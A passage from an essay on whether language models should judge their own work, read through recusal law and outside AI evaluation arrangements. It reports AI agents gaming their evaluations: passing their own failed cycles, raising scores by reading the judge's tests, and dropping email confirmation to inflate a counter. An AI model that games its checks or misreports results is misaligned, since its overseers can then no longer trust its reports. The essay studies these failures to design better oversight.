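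Rhodes also tried using another model as a referee, in an experiment on the EU's AI Act. The procedure accepted a fixed check only if its results matched the referee's verdicts on every example in a set. Rhodes's comparison leaves out conditions on which the referee gave the same verdict every time. Of the remaining conditions, the procedure accepted checks for 27, and 18 of those (67%) really could be settled by a check. The share among all the remaining conditions was 62%, so the referee's agreement added almost nothing. Rhodes argues that the referee has the same blind spots as the panel because it is the same kind of model.

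### Auditing the judge

Google has published advice on auditing language-model judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends running a judge several times on the same output to see whether the scores change, and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. It also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and at least two different models on the same output.

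According to Lagonsin, Google wants the comparison with experts to correct for agreement by chance. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are acceptable and a judge passes all 100. It agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the five bad answers. Passing every answer without reading it would give the same 95%, so the judge's agreement after the correction is zero.

These checks would catch an erratic or lenient judge, but one biased towards its own work could pass them. A judge that always favours its own work gives stable scores, and a second model from the same family may share the bias. Agreement with experts can also be high overall if the judge's own answers are a small part of the test, much as GPT-5's overall accuracy on code did not show its leniency towards its own programs. To find this bias, a developer has to calculate the judge's error rate separately for its own answers,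 related models' answers and all other answers.

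## Does the legal rule apply to a judge with nothing to gain?

An audit can show that a model scores its own work too leniently, but a lawyer might still object that *nemo iudex* is the wrong rule to invoke, because the model gains nothing. Lord Cottenham owned canal shares, and the Ohio mayor received twelve dollars. A language model makes no money by giving itself nine out of ten, and in most tests it is never given the result. If the rule exists to keep self-interest out of judgement, there seems little reason to apply it to a judge that has no interests.

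The law once came close to exempting judges who had nothing to gain. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that at common law, judges could not hear a case if they were a party to it or had a direct financial stake, but bias alone did not disqualify them. Blackstone thought the law should not suppose that a judge could show favour. In 1876, a Texas court let a judge preside over the prosecution of a theft in which he was the victim.

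Legislators found this too narrow. The first federal recusal statute, in 1792, also excluded judges who had acted as counsel for either side. According to a volume from Oregon State University, Congress first imposed recusal duties on Supreme Court justices in 1948, requiring them to step aside if they had been material witnesses in the case. Thomas argued that the Constitution requires less than these statutes. But courts have also come to exclude judges who had no money at stake, for at least two reasons.

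### A cause instead of shares

In November 1998 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from arrest. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, had joined the appeal to argue for that result. Lord Hoffmann, one of the three in the majority, was the unpaid chairman of a charity that Amnesty controlled, and the parties had not been told.

Nobody stood to make money from the outcome. Browne-Wilkinson also declined to treat Hoffmann as if he were Amnesty, since Hoffmann took no part in running it. But Browne-Wilkinson still held that a judge is a judge in his own cause if he promotes the same cause, in the same organisation, as one of the parties. The House set aside its earlier ruling and ordered a new hearing before different judges.

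Lord Goff agreed, and said the result followed from Hoffmann's position in the charity and the charity's ties to Amnesty, whether or not Hoffmann held any view about extraditing Pinochet. So the House disqualified him without finding that he had a financial motive, a bias or even an opinion. But Browne-Wilkinson stressed that judges may still hear cases involving charities whose work they support. They normally need to withdraw or disclose the link only if they are an active trustee or director of a charity that is closely allied to a party and acting with it.

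### Judges who had already taken a side

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Murchison* (1955) concerned a Michigan law that let a single judge act as a grand jury, the body that investigates suspected crimes and brings charges. The judge questioned Murchison, a Detroit policeman, in secret about gambling and bribery, decided that he was lying, and charged him with contempt of court. He also charged White, a witness who had refused to answer without a lawyer. The same judge then tried both men in public and convicted them.

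The Supreme Court overturned the convictions. It held that a judge who has made an accusation cannot be wholly disinterested in whether it succeeds. Three justices dissented, arguing that nobody had shown this judge was biased, and that his only interest was in keeping order, which every judge shares. They also pointed out that federal judges could punish contempt committed in front of them in open court. That is a fair criticism of where the majority drew the line, but it doesn't justify letting accusers judge their own accusations.

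In *Williams*, the judge's earlier involvement was briefer and much longer ago. Ronald Castille was the district attorney of Philadelphia when his office prosecuted Terrance Williams for murder. A prosecutor sent him a page-and-a-half memo, and he wrote on it that she could seek the death penalty. A lower court later lifted Williams's death sentence after finding that the prosecution had hidden evidence. Nearly thirty years after that note, Castille, by then Chief Justice of Pennsylvania, joined a unanimous decision to reinstate the sentence.

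The Supreme Court ruled five to three that Castille should have withdrawn. Justice Kennedy, again writing for the majority, saw a risk that a former prosecutor would be "psychologically wedded" to the earlier position and would avoid, perhaps unconsciously, seeming to have been wrong. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* called the rule new but narrow, because it covers only judges who, as prosecutors, had a significant, personal part in a critical decision.

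Chief Justice Roberts dissented because Castille's two decisions were about different issues. Castille had approved a request for the death penalty, and the later case was about whether Williams could raise a late complaint over evidence. Castille could rule against the prosecution on that issue without admitting any mistake of his own. Roberts accepted that it might be reasonable to exclude Castille from a challenge to the death penalty decision itself.

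### Which judge does a model resemble?

| Case | What tied the judge to the case | Closest arrangement in AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Dimes* | Shares in one of the parties | A company marks its own product and advertises the result |
| *Pinochet (No 2)* | An unpaid post in a body allied to a party | A model marks the work of its maker's other models |
| *Murchison* | Making the accusation and witnessing the events | A model marks work it has just done, in the same conversation |
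| *Williams* | Approving an important step decades earlier | A model marks its own answer in a new conversation |

A model that grades its own answer most resembles the judges in *Murchison* and *Williams*. It has already taken a position on the question, and the experiments suggest that judges tend to agree with conclusions they have reached before. Roberts objected to the majority in *Williams* that Castille faced a new question as a judge. The case for recusal is stronger for a model asked whether its answer is right, because it faces the same question it has just answered.

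The comparison with *Williams* is weaker when a model evaluates its own answer in a new conversation. It does not remember writing the answer, so it can hardly be reluctant to admit a mistake. GPT-5 still overlooked many of its own bugs when nobody had told it whose they were, probably because whatever led it to make a mistake also led it to miss the mistake. A judge hearing an appeal against their own decision would be prone to miss their mistakes for the same reason, even if they had forgotten the first hearing.

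Earlier involvement does not always disqualify a judge, however. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) cites *Liteky v. United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that judges who form a low opinion of a defendant from the evidence may carry on with the case, because they formed that opinion by judging. By the same reasoning, a model that has marked half a set of essays can mark the rest, even if it has formed views about what makes a good one, but a problem arises if it also wrote one of the essays.

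*Pinochet* fits related models better. A sibling model did not write the answer, but it comes from the same organisation as the model that did, and Goff's reasoning did not require Hoffmann to care about the result. The fit is still loose, because the House relied on Amnesty having joined the case to argue for one side, and two models do not share a cause just because they share a developer. The measurements are a better reason to exclude siblings than the precedent is.

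### The company behind the model

When a developer uses its own model to evaluate its own product, the model's lack of interests matters less because the company has an interest in the result. The company picks the judge, writes the instructions, and gains customers if the score is high. On this view, the company is judging its own cause, using the model as its instrument.

*Dr. Bonham's Case* supports this reading. Vermeule points out that the fines presumably went to the College's treasury and not to the censors who imposed them, but Coke still objected. The censors acted for a body that gained from convictions, whether or not they gained personally. A model that marks its developer's work is in much the same position.

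But the developer's stake doesn't explain every case. The Stanford team that compared medical answers wasn't selling any of the eight models, and all eight still favoured their own work. A programmer who asks a model to check the code it has just written wants to hear about the bugs. In both examples, the person asking for the verdict wants an accurate one, so the objection to the judge must be based on its earlier involvement or its measured bias.

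A model comes closest to having something to gain when its verdicts on its own answers are used to train it, because they affect what it becomes. Calling that a gain assumes that the model wants to stay as it is or to spread its habits, and the experiments on self-preference give no evidence that it does. If the model favors its own answers, the harm to the training is the same whether or not it has such a wish.

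The no-stake objection therefore fails as an account of modern law. Courts have excluded judges for their associations and for what they did earlier, without asking what they stood to gain. But the objection is right that the language about temptation and greed in the older cases does not describe a language model.

### What a rerun changes

In *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process* (1986), Redish and Marshall argue that independence is hard to guarantee case by case, so the law should protect it with fixed rules. They would tolerate a possible bias only when courts cannot remove it without severe institutional harm.

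Language models can be checked for bias case by case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was even-handed on simple instructions but lenient towards its own code. A fixed rule would bar it from marking its own work on either task, while a rule based on measurement would bar it only from marking its own code.

Replacing recusal with tests for bias would require a reliable standard to test against. A developer with an answer key can measure the bias precisely, but also has less need for a language-model judge. The judge is more useful when quality is a matter of opinion, and then the developer can only test it against other models or a few human readers. The result may also no longer hold when the company releases a new version. A fixed rule of recusal therefore makes most sense for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to show that the judge is fair.

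A developer can also undo a biased model's vote more easily than a court can undo a judge's. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court was unanimous, so Castille's vote was not decisive, but the U.S. Supreme Court still vacated the decision because judges discuss cases with one another and an interested judge may have persuaded the rest. Pennsylvania objected that the other judges might still be under his influence at a rehearing. The Court accepted that it could not guarantee complete relief but ordered a rehearing anyway.

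If eight models rank answers separately, none of them can persuade the others, and a script can delete one model's votes and recalculate the result. Kennedy's reasoning applies again when models read each other's opinions before they vote. Deleting the author's vote then doesn't remove the author's influence on the other votes, so the developer has to run the whole discussion again without the author.

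### Who can object, and who can consent?

The *nemo iudex* rule protects the people whose case the judge decides. Many AI evaluations involve no such people. If a researcher tests two versions of a model in private, an unfair score harms neither version and misleads only the researcher. Job applicants whose résumés a model ranks are much closer to parties in court, as is a small company whose product ranks low in a public ranking.

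Having no parties also means nobody goes looking for the conflict. Pinochet's lawyers, whose client had every reason to pursue one, wrote to Amnesty's solicitors after hearing rumours about Hoffmann's wife, who worked at Amnesty. An anonymous caller then told the lawyers that Hoffmann himself was a director of an Amnesty charity, and Amnesty's solicitors confirmed this in a letter that arrived the next day. Few readers of a benchmark have such a reason to investigate, and few can find out which model marked the answers if the organisers don't say.

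Parties can also waive the rule by accepting a judge with a conflict. Lawyers for the prosecution argued that Pinochet had done so by taking his complaint to the Home Secretary first. Browne-Wilkinson rejected this, because a waiver counts only if the person acts freely and knows all the facts, and Pinochet's solicitors had only just learned of the directorship. Judges sometimes withdraw even when the parties consent. Lord Wensleydale, who owned shares in a railway company appealing to the House of Lords, did so in 1858 although counsel said they had no objection.

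Someone who asks a chatbot to check an essay it wrote has agreed to the arrangement in some sense, but few users know that the model may miss errors in its own work that it would catch in someone else's. By Browne-Wilkinson's standard, then, most of them have not waived the rule. A developer could fix that by stating the error rates next to the verdict. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so an employer can accept the risk of a biased screening model for itself but not for its applicants.

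### When no other judge is available

The rule of necessity lets a disqualified judge sit when every available judge would be disqualified too. The earliest recorded example is from 1430, when an English court allowed the Chancellor of Oxford to judge a case to which he was a party, because there was no provision for appointing anyone else.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). Congress had passed laws in four successive years to stop or reduce pay rises for senior officials, including federal judges. Thirteen judges sued under a constitutional clause that forbids Congress to cut a judge's pay. Every federal judge had an interest in the outcome. The trial court gave the case to a newly appointed judge whom the first two years' claims did not cover, but the Supreme Court considered that judge to have an interest too.

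The Court decided the case anyway, because otherwise the judges who sued would have had no court to go to and the public would have had no answer. The judges won on two of the four years, because in those years Congress had acted after the rises took effect. In the other two it had acted in time. The mixed result is mildly reassuring, but it does not show that the Court was impartial, since nobody knows what a court with no interest in the money would have decided.

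Roger Taney, Chief Justice during the American Civil War, had taken the opposite view when Congress taxed judges' salaries. In an 1863 letter to the Treasury Secretary, which appears in *Taney discussion of income tax from AUC notes* (2026), he wrote that no federal judge could properly decide the question because all of them had an interest in it. Vermeule thinks declining to decide deserves more respect than it gets. If a case can't proceed without a biased judge, perhaps it should not proceed at all, and courts already decline to decide cases for many other reasons. He thinks a better justification for letting judges hear such cases is that it protects them from politicians who might punish them through their pay.

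Courts can often avoid the problem by finding a substitute judge. Aaron Bayer, a lawyer at Wiggin and Dana, collected examples in a 2019 article on the firm's site. After a man attempted to bomb the federal courthouse in Chicago, a judge from New York presided over his trial, and judges from another region heard his appeal. In Texas in 1925, every member of the state supreme court belonged to a fraternal society that was suing, so the governor appointed three women to hear the case.

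Developers can rarely plead necessity for a public benchmark, since they can usually rent a rival's model or download an open one. The plea is more plausible when the work is secret, or so difficult that only the newest model can follow it. Even then, a developer can ask human experts or split the task into pieces that a weaker judge can check. It can also take Taney's option and report that it has no trustworthy score. This may delay a release, but it does less harm than leaving a constitutional question open.

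Necessity does apply to biases that all the candidate judges share. Bayer describes a Virginia case about lawyers' pay in which the plaintiffs sued the chief judge of their region, and a judge came from another region to hear it. When they asked him to withdraw as well, he refused because every federal judge had the same institutional interest. Similarly, if all language models overrate long answers, that is a reason to ask a person to judge rather than to choose a different model.

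### Vermeule's case against the rule

Vermeule argues more broadly that *nemo iudex* is a half-truth. American legislators set their own salaries and often draw their own districts, and judges decide whether they are too biased to hear a case. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate doctors, bring charges against them and then decide the charges, an arrangement close to the one in *Dr. Bonham's Case*. Vermeule concludes that designers of institutions have to weigh impartiality against cost, expertise, independence and the willingness of officials to act.

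Players in local tennis tournaments call their own lines until the final rounds because the organisers can't afford referees for every match. Each player can retaliate for a bad call, which keeps both fairly honest for a while, but Vermeule expects more selfish calls as the match nears its end and there is less time to retaliate. A model checking its own draft has no opponent who can retaliate.

Cost is a weaker reason for letting AI systems evaluate themselves than it seems. Human judges are expensive, but an outside model usually costs about as much to run as the model being evaluated, so a benchmark organiser saves little by letting a model mark itself. Self-evaluation is easier to justify within a long task, where an agent may check its work hundreds of times and an outside review of every step would slow it down.

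Vermeule suggests adding precautions until the next one costs more than it is worth. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them faulty, and catches 62 of the faults itself without raising any false alarms. An outside model then reviews the remaining 938 programs for £1 each and finds 19 of the 38 faults left, at a cost of about £49 per fault. A second outside review with the same price and detection rate would cost about £97 per fault. If a fault costs £60 to repair later, the developer should pay for the first outside review but not the second. If a fault could leak medical records, both reviews are worth the money.

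Expertise is a better argument for letting a model judge itself. A fairer outsider may miss more bugs, as Llama 4 Scout would if it replaced GPT-5. It makes sense to compare what share of the *same* errors the model and the outsider each catch, which a developer can measure on a sample before choosing.

The framers of the American Constitution had to weigh impartiality against independence when deciding how to pay legislators. James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay, but he also opposed letting the states pay them, because that would make them depend on the states. The delegates let Congress set its own salaries. A developer that uses a rival's model for its evaluations faces a similar choice, since the rival could change or withdraw the model and may see unreleased work. Running a downloaded model on the developer's own computers avoids those particular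 problems.

Vermeule's remaining consideration is what *The Federalist* called energy, meaning that people with a stake in a matter are more likely to act on it. A model needs no stake to act, but self-review has a similar practical advantage because a model can check itself immediately and every time, whereas an outside review may come late or never.

None of this justifies self-judgement in general. Vermeule also recommends substitute protections, which leave the interested judge in place and limit the damage. For example, each house of Congress decides whether to expel its own members, but expulsion needs a two-thirds vote. A developer could let a model reject its own work but not give that work final approval. Self-preference mostly leads a model to pass work that should fail, so its criticism of its own answer is generally more believable than its praise.

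### Knowing the case best

Jennifer Page's *Many Men Are Good Judges in Their Own Case* (2015) goes further than Vermeule. John Locke had argued that people need a state partly because victims who punish their own wrongdoers would go too far. Page questions this with the example of restorative justice, in which victims and offenders meet and help decide how to repair the harm. Victims in these meetings are often less vengeful than Locke feared, and they know things about the crime that a judge does not. But they share the decision with the offender, usually with someone guiding the discussion, so the example is a better argument for hearing from the person closest to a case than for leaving the decision to that person.

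Language models may have some inside knowledge of this kind. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained other models to make the same predictions from a record of what the first models had done. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly just under half the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly just under a third of the time. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

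Later work has been less encouraging. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) compared 21 open models' answers about grammar and wording with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers did. Any inside knowledge therefore seems to depend on the task and perhaps on special training.

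A model can also know what it would answer without knowing whether that answer is right. Even if it predicts its own answers perfectly, it might predict that it will say 75 when the correct figure is 80, and then mark 75 as correct. Self-knowledge is more useful for questions such as which steps the model skipped, how sure it was, or what it would do if a user asked for something dangerous.

*Murchison* shows what to do with a judge who has knowledge like this. When the Michigan judge convicted White, he said White had been insolent and defiant in the secret hearing, and admitted that the record did not show it. He knew more about that hearing than any witness White could call. The Supreme Court treated this as a reason for him to be a witness rather than the judge, because White's lawyer could not properly cross-examine the man who would decide the case.

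A developer can make the same division. The model that did the work reviews it first, corrects what it can, and reports what it did and where it was unsure. Someone else tests the report by asking further questions, rerunning the code or looking up the sources, and decides whether to accept the result. This keeps most of the benefit Vermeule and Page see in an informed judge, but it works only if the final judge can check at least the important parts of the report. When the work is too difficult for that, the final judge has to trust the report, and the model is again judging its own work.

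## What separation between judge and judged would satisfy the rule?

Bringing in a different judge is only a start. The judge also needs evidence, instructions and a secure position, and if all of these come from the judged side, the verdict largely comes from there too. Structural separation means arranging an evaluation so that its fairness doesn't rest on the judge's self-restraint. It has five main conditions:

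- The judge is a different model with a different lineage. Otherwise it tends to share the author's mistakes and to like the author's style.
- The judge has evidence that the judged system did not supply. Otherwise a good account of bad work can pass.
- The judged system can't alter the judge or study its tests. Otherwise an agent can raise its score without improving its work.
- Somebody other than the judged party appoints and pays the judge. Otherwise the judge has a reason to please whoever can replace it, which is close to Kennedy's worry in *Caperton* about a man who chooses his own judge.
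- The judge is free to publish what it finds. Otherwise a company can commission several assessments and release the kindest.

Lineage, evidence and control are mostly engineering problems, and a programmer who only wants to find the bugs in a model's code needs to address only these three. Appointment and publication concern the company behind the model, and they matter once somebody could gain from a flattering verdict, for instance by advertising it.

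### Measuring the distance between builder and checker

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines independent checkers as technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, objects that two organisations can be separate in all these ways and still use the same language model, one to write a program and the other to check it. What matters is whether the checker misses the flaws that the builder tends to make, and Ghanem proposes measuring this for each pair:

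**Share of work with an undetected flaw = builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate + covariance**

The covariance between the builder's and the checker's failure rates is positive if both do worst on the same tasks. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder leaves a flaw in 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. The checker misses 10% of flaws in easy tasks and 50% in hard tasks, an average of 30%. If their failures were unrelated, 3% of the programs would contain an undetected flaw (10% × 30%). Instead, 4.6% do, because most of the builder's flaws are in hard tasks, where the checker is weakest.

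Dividing 4.6 by 3 gives about 1.5, which Ghanem calls the coincident-failure ratio. It also equals the checker's miss rate on the builder's flaws (46%) divided by its miss rate on flaws somebody else planted (30%). A ratio of 1 means the builder and the checker fail independently.

Pombal and colleagues' ratio for self-preference is nearly the same measure, so the same cautions apply. Subtle bugs can raise the ratio even if the builder and checker have nothing in common, and a checker that misses most flaws, no matter whose work they are in, can still score a perfect 1.

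Ghanem lists six things that builder and checker may share: training data, model lineage, the training procedure and vendor, the surrounding tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using another company's model removes the shared vendor and part of the shared lineage, but often leaves the training data in common. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and that the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem hypothesizes that models that write, defend and attack the same software all fail together, but nobody has yet measured this.

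Human reviewers can lose their independence as well. In another experiment Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. One precaution, which takes almost no extra effort, is to have reviewers form their own opinion before they see the model's.

### Evidence from outside the transcript

In Park and Choi's experiment with the sign-up page, counting sign-ups was a better way to judge the agent's work than having a stronger model read it. To keep the agent from reaching the program that did the counting, the researchers put the two on separate networks with no route between them. Before every run, they had the agent try to fetch a secret string from the counter's machine, and they started only if it failed. They also searched everything the agent wrote for the string and never found it.

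One proposal for real deployments is an evaluator that runs as a separate process and reads a company's database, web analytics and history of code changes instead of the agent's conversation. New records can be added but existing ones can't be overwritten, so the agent can't change the record of what it did. If the evaluator finds no improvement in this outside data, it leaves a rejection notice that the agent must read at the start of its next cycle.

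The idea came from a consumer web service where an agent ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. While the agent judged itself, it accepted every cycle it evaluated, although the service was not growing. Its behaviour changed once acceptance depended on external results. Park and Choi treat this only as motivation, since one case can't establish the cause. They have not tested the overwriting rule or the other supporting parts separately.

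A developer can keep the judge's measurements private and still let the agent learn from its verdicts. In three further runs, the agent learned only whether the judge had accepted each change, not the sign-up count. It finished with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when it saw the count, a small gap for so few runs.

Independent records still have to measure the right thing. Park and Choi's counter rewarded the agent for dropping email confirmation, and a more independent counter would have done the same.

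### Tests the agent can't read

An agent that can read its judge's tests doesn't need to tamper with them to raise its score. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a program, a judge scores it, and the model tries to write a better one, often for dozens of rounds. None of the rival systems examined in the paper kept the judge's code private, and three directed their components to read it.

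The team's own system, EvoTrias, gives the agent the aim, the constraints and an explanation of the score, but hides the test cases. The agent's instructions forbid it from reading the judge's files, and a filter on its tools blocks any attempt to do so. Where the task allows, the judge also runs as a separate service that only accepts a program and returns a result.

To find out what the secrecy achieves, Ai and colleagues had EvoTrias and two versions of a rival system, CORAL, design a filter for noisy signals with the judge's code hidden and then with it exposed. Exposure raised the average score on the official tests by 0.093, a large gain given that scores with hidden code ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. On new kinds of signal and noise, the average gain was only 0.009. With the code exposed, EvoTrias's programs were slightly worse, scoring 0.020 lower on the new signals, even though they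 scored 0.070 higher on the official tests.

The single-agent version of CORAL kept a gain of 0.066 on the new signals, perhaps because the judge's code also helped it understand the task. Hiding the code can therefore withhold legitimate help. A fuller public description of the task might supply that help without revealing the test cases. In another task, packing circles into a square, exposing the judge's code changed the score by less than 1%. That task has only one problem, so an agent that fits its work to the test has solved the problem.

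These results come from three runs per setting, and the judge was an ordinary program with no stylistic preferences. Secrecy stops an agent from studying its judge, but it wouldn't make a language-model judge from the agent's own family impartial, because that judge would still share the agent's habits.

### Proof checkers, and who writes the specification

Tests and other fixed checks are not biased toward one model's style, so they make good judges where they apply. The strictest is a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a model writes a program and a proof that the program works, a user can rely on the checker without trusting the model. Ghanem recommends such tools over language-model judges wherever they exist.

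A proof of this kind shows that a program meets its specification, the written statement of what the program should do. Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants a program to reprice its £80 coat after a 25% cut and a 25% rise. A model writes the specification and wrongly states that the final price must equal the original. A program that returns £80 meets this specification, and the proof checker will accept a proof of this, although the right answer is £75. The checker misses the error, despite being independent, because the model wrote the specification it checks against.

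Tests have the same weakness if the model writes them. Ghanem describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program from the same specification. Many versions failed on the same inputs, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Ghanem sees this as a reason to leave decisions about the specification to the people the system is for. That is a smaller job than checking all the code, though it may be harder.

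Fixed checks also leave gaps. A tool that looks for memory errors won't catch a hospital program showing one patient another's records. Even the correctness proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, relies on assumptions about the hardware and the start-up code. For essays or advice, such a proof usually isn't possible.

### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

A company can build all of these safeguards and still choose a lenient judge or suppress a bad result. The best evidence on how appointment and pay affect a judge comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

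In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different audit system. For two years, these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated the measurements at a random fifth of the audited sites. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

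Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Their owners presumably saw less point in paying for an audit that would no longer hide their pollution.

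The experiment changed how inspectors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Smoke is also easier to judge than an AI model, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number. AI companies could still copy the scheme by paying into a common fund, letting someone else choose the evaluators at random, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests.

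Choosing evaluators by lot requires a reasonable number of qualified candidates, but there are few for the most advanced models. The nonprofit METR, one of the best known, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Visitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's requirements for an evaluator. It describes an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices.

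A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms and describes a six-week pilot starting in early December.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each member of its team |
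| Who pays | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace, and says evaluators must not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
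| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because a company's newest and least familiar models are often unreleased.

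Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months on different terms, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on disclosure. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, the public may therefore hear of it only if OpenAI agrees.

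Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access doesn't compare with an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but doubts that Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will act as an outside check. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the work to a contractor's. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which counts in its favour, but an observer could still wonder whether a second offer might follow.

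### Does METR pass the test?

METR has already published several findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. It agreed with the claim but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, the staff survey used as evidence was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but said that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

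The redactions are more troubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than EconoTimes describes. The company's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

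Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic allows it.

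METR's criticisms are decent evidence that it isn't biased in Anthropic's favour. But the *nemo iudex* rule can apply without actual bias, and a fair-minded observer who knew about the friendships, the choice of evaluator and the redactions could reasonably see a real possibility of bias. So Gyges is probably right about recusal. If METR did withdraw, though, the work would fall to people with less experience or to Anthropic itself, and the rule of necessity exists for that kind of shortage. The shortage supports keeping METR for now while training more evaluators, but it is a poor reason to let Anthropic choose among them.

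Working for several companies at once makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the report. A company that refused to take part next time would stand out, which gives METR some leverage that a contract with one company does not.

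### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act mixes self-assessment with outside assessment. For most uses it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, developers can check their own systems against its requirements. Outside organisations, called notified bodies, assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. These bodies must be independent of the developer, but the developer normally chooses one and pays its fee. Gujarat's factories hired their auditors in the same way before the experiment.

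Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, also evaluate their own models first. The European Commission can run its own evaluation if the developer's information is insufficient or the model could cause large-scale harm. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, that the Commission can restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

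Experts appointed by the Commission would meet the condition on appointment much better than METR does at Anthropic. But the Commission can evaluate models without having a duty to evaluate each one, so for many models the developer's own verdict is the only one.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator would have fewer requirements to hold a company to.

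The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have the access that METR has at Anthropic, but their employer would be one the company can't replace. However, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and models change a good deal in that time.

### What separation costs

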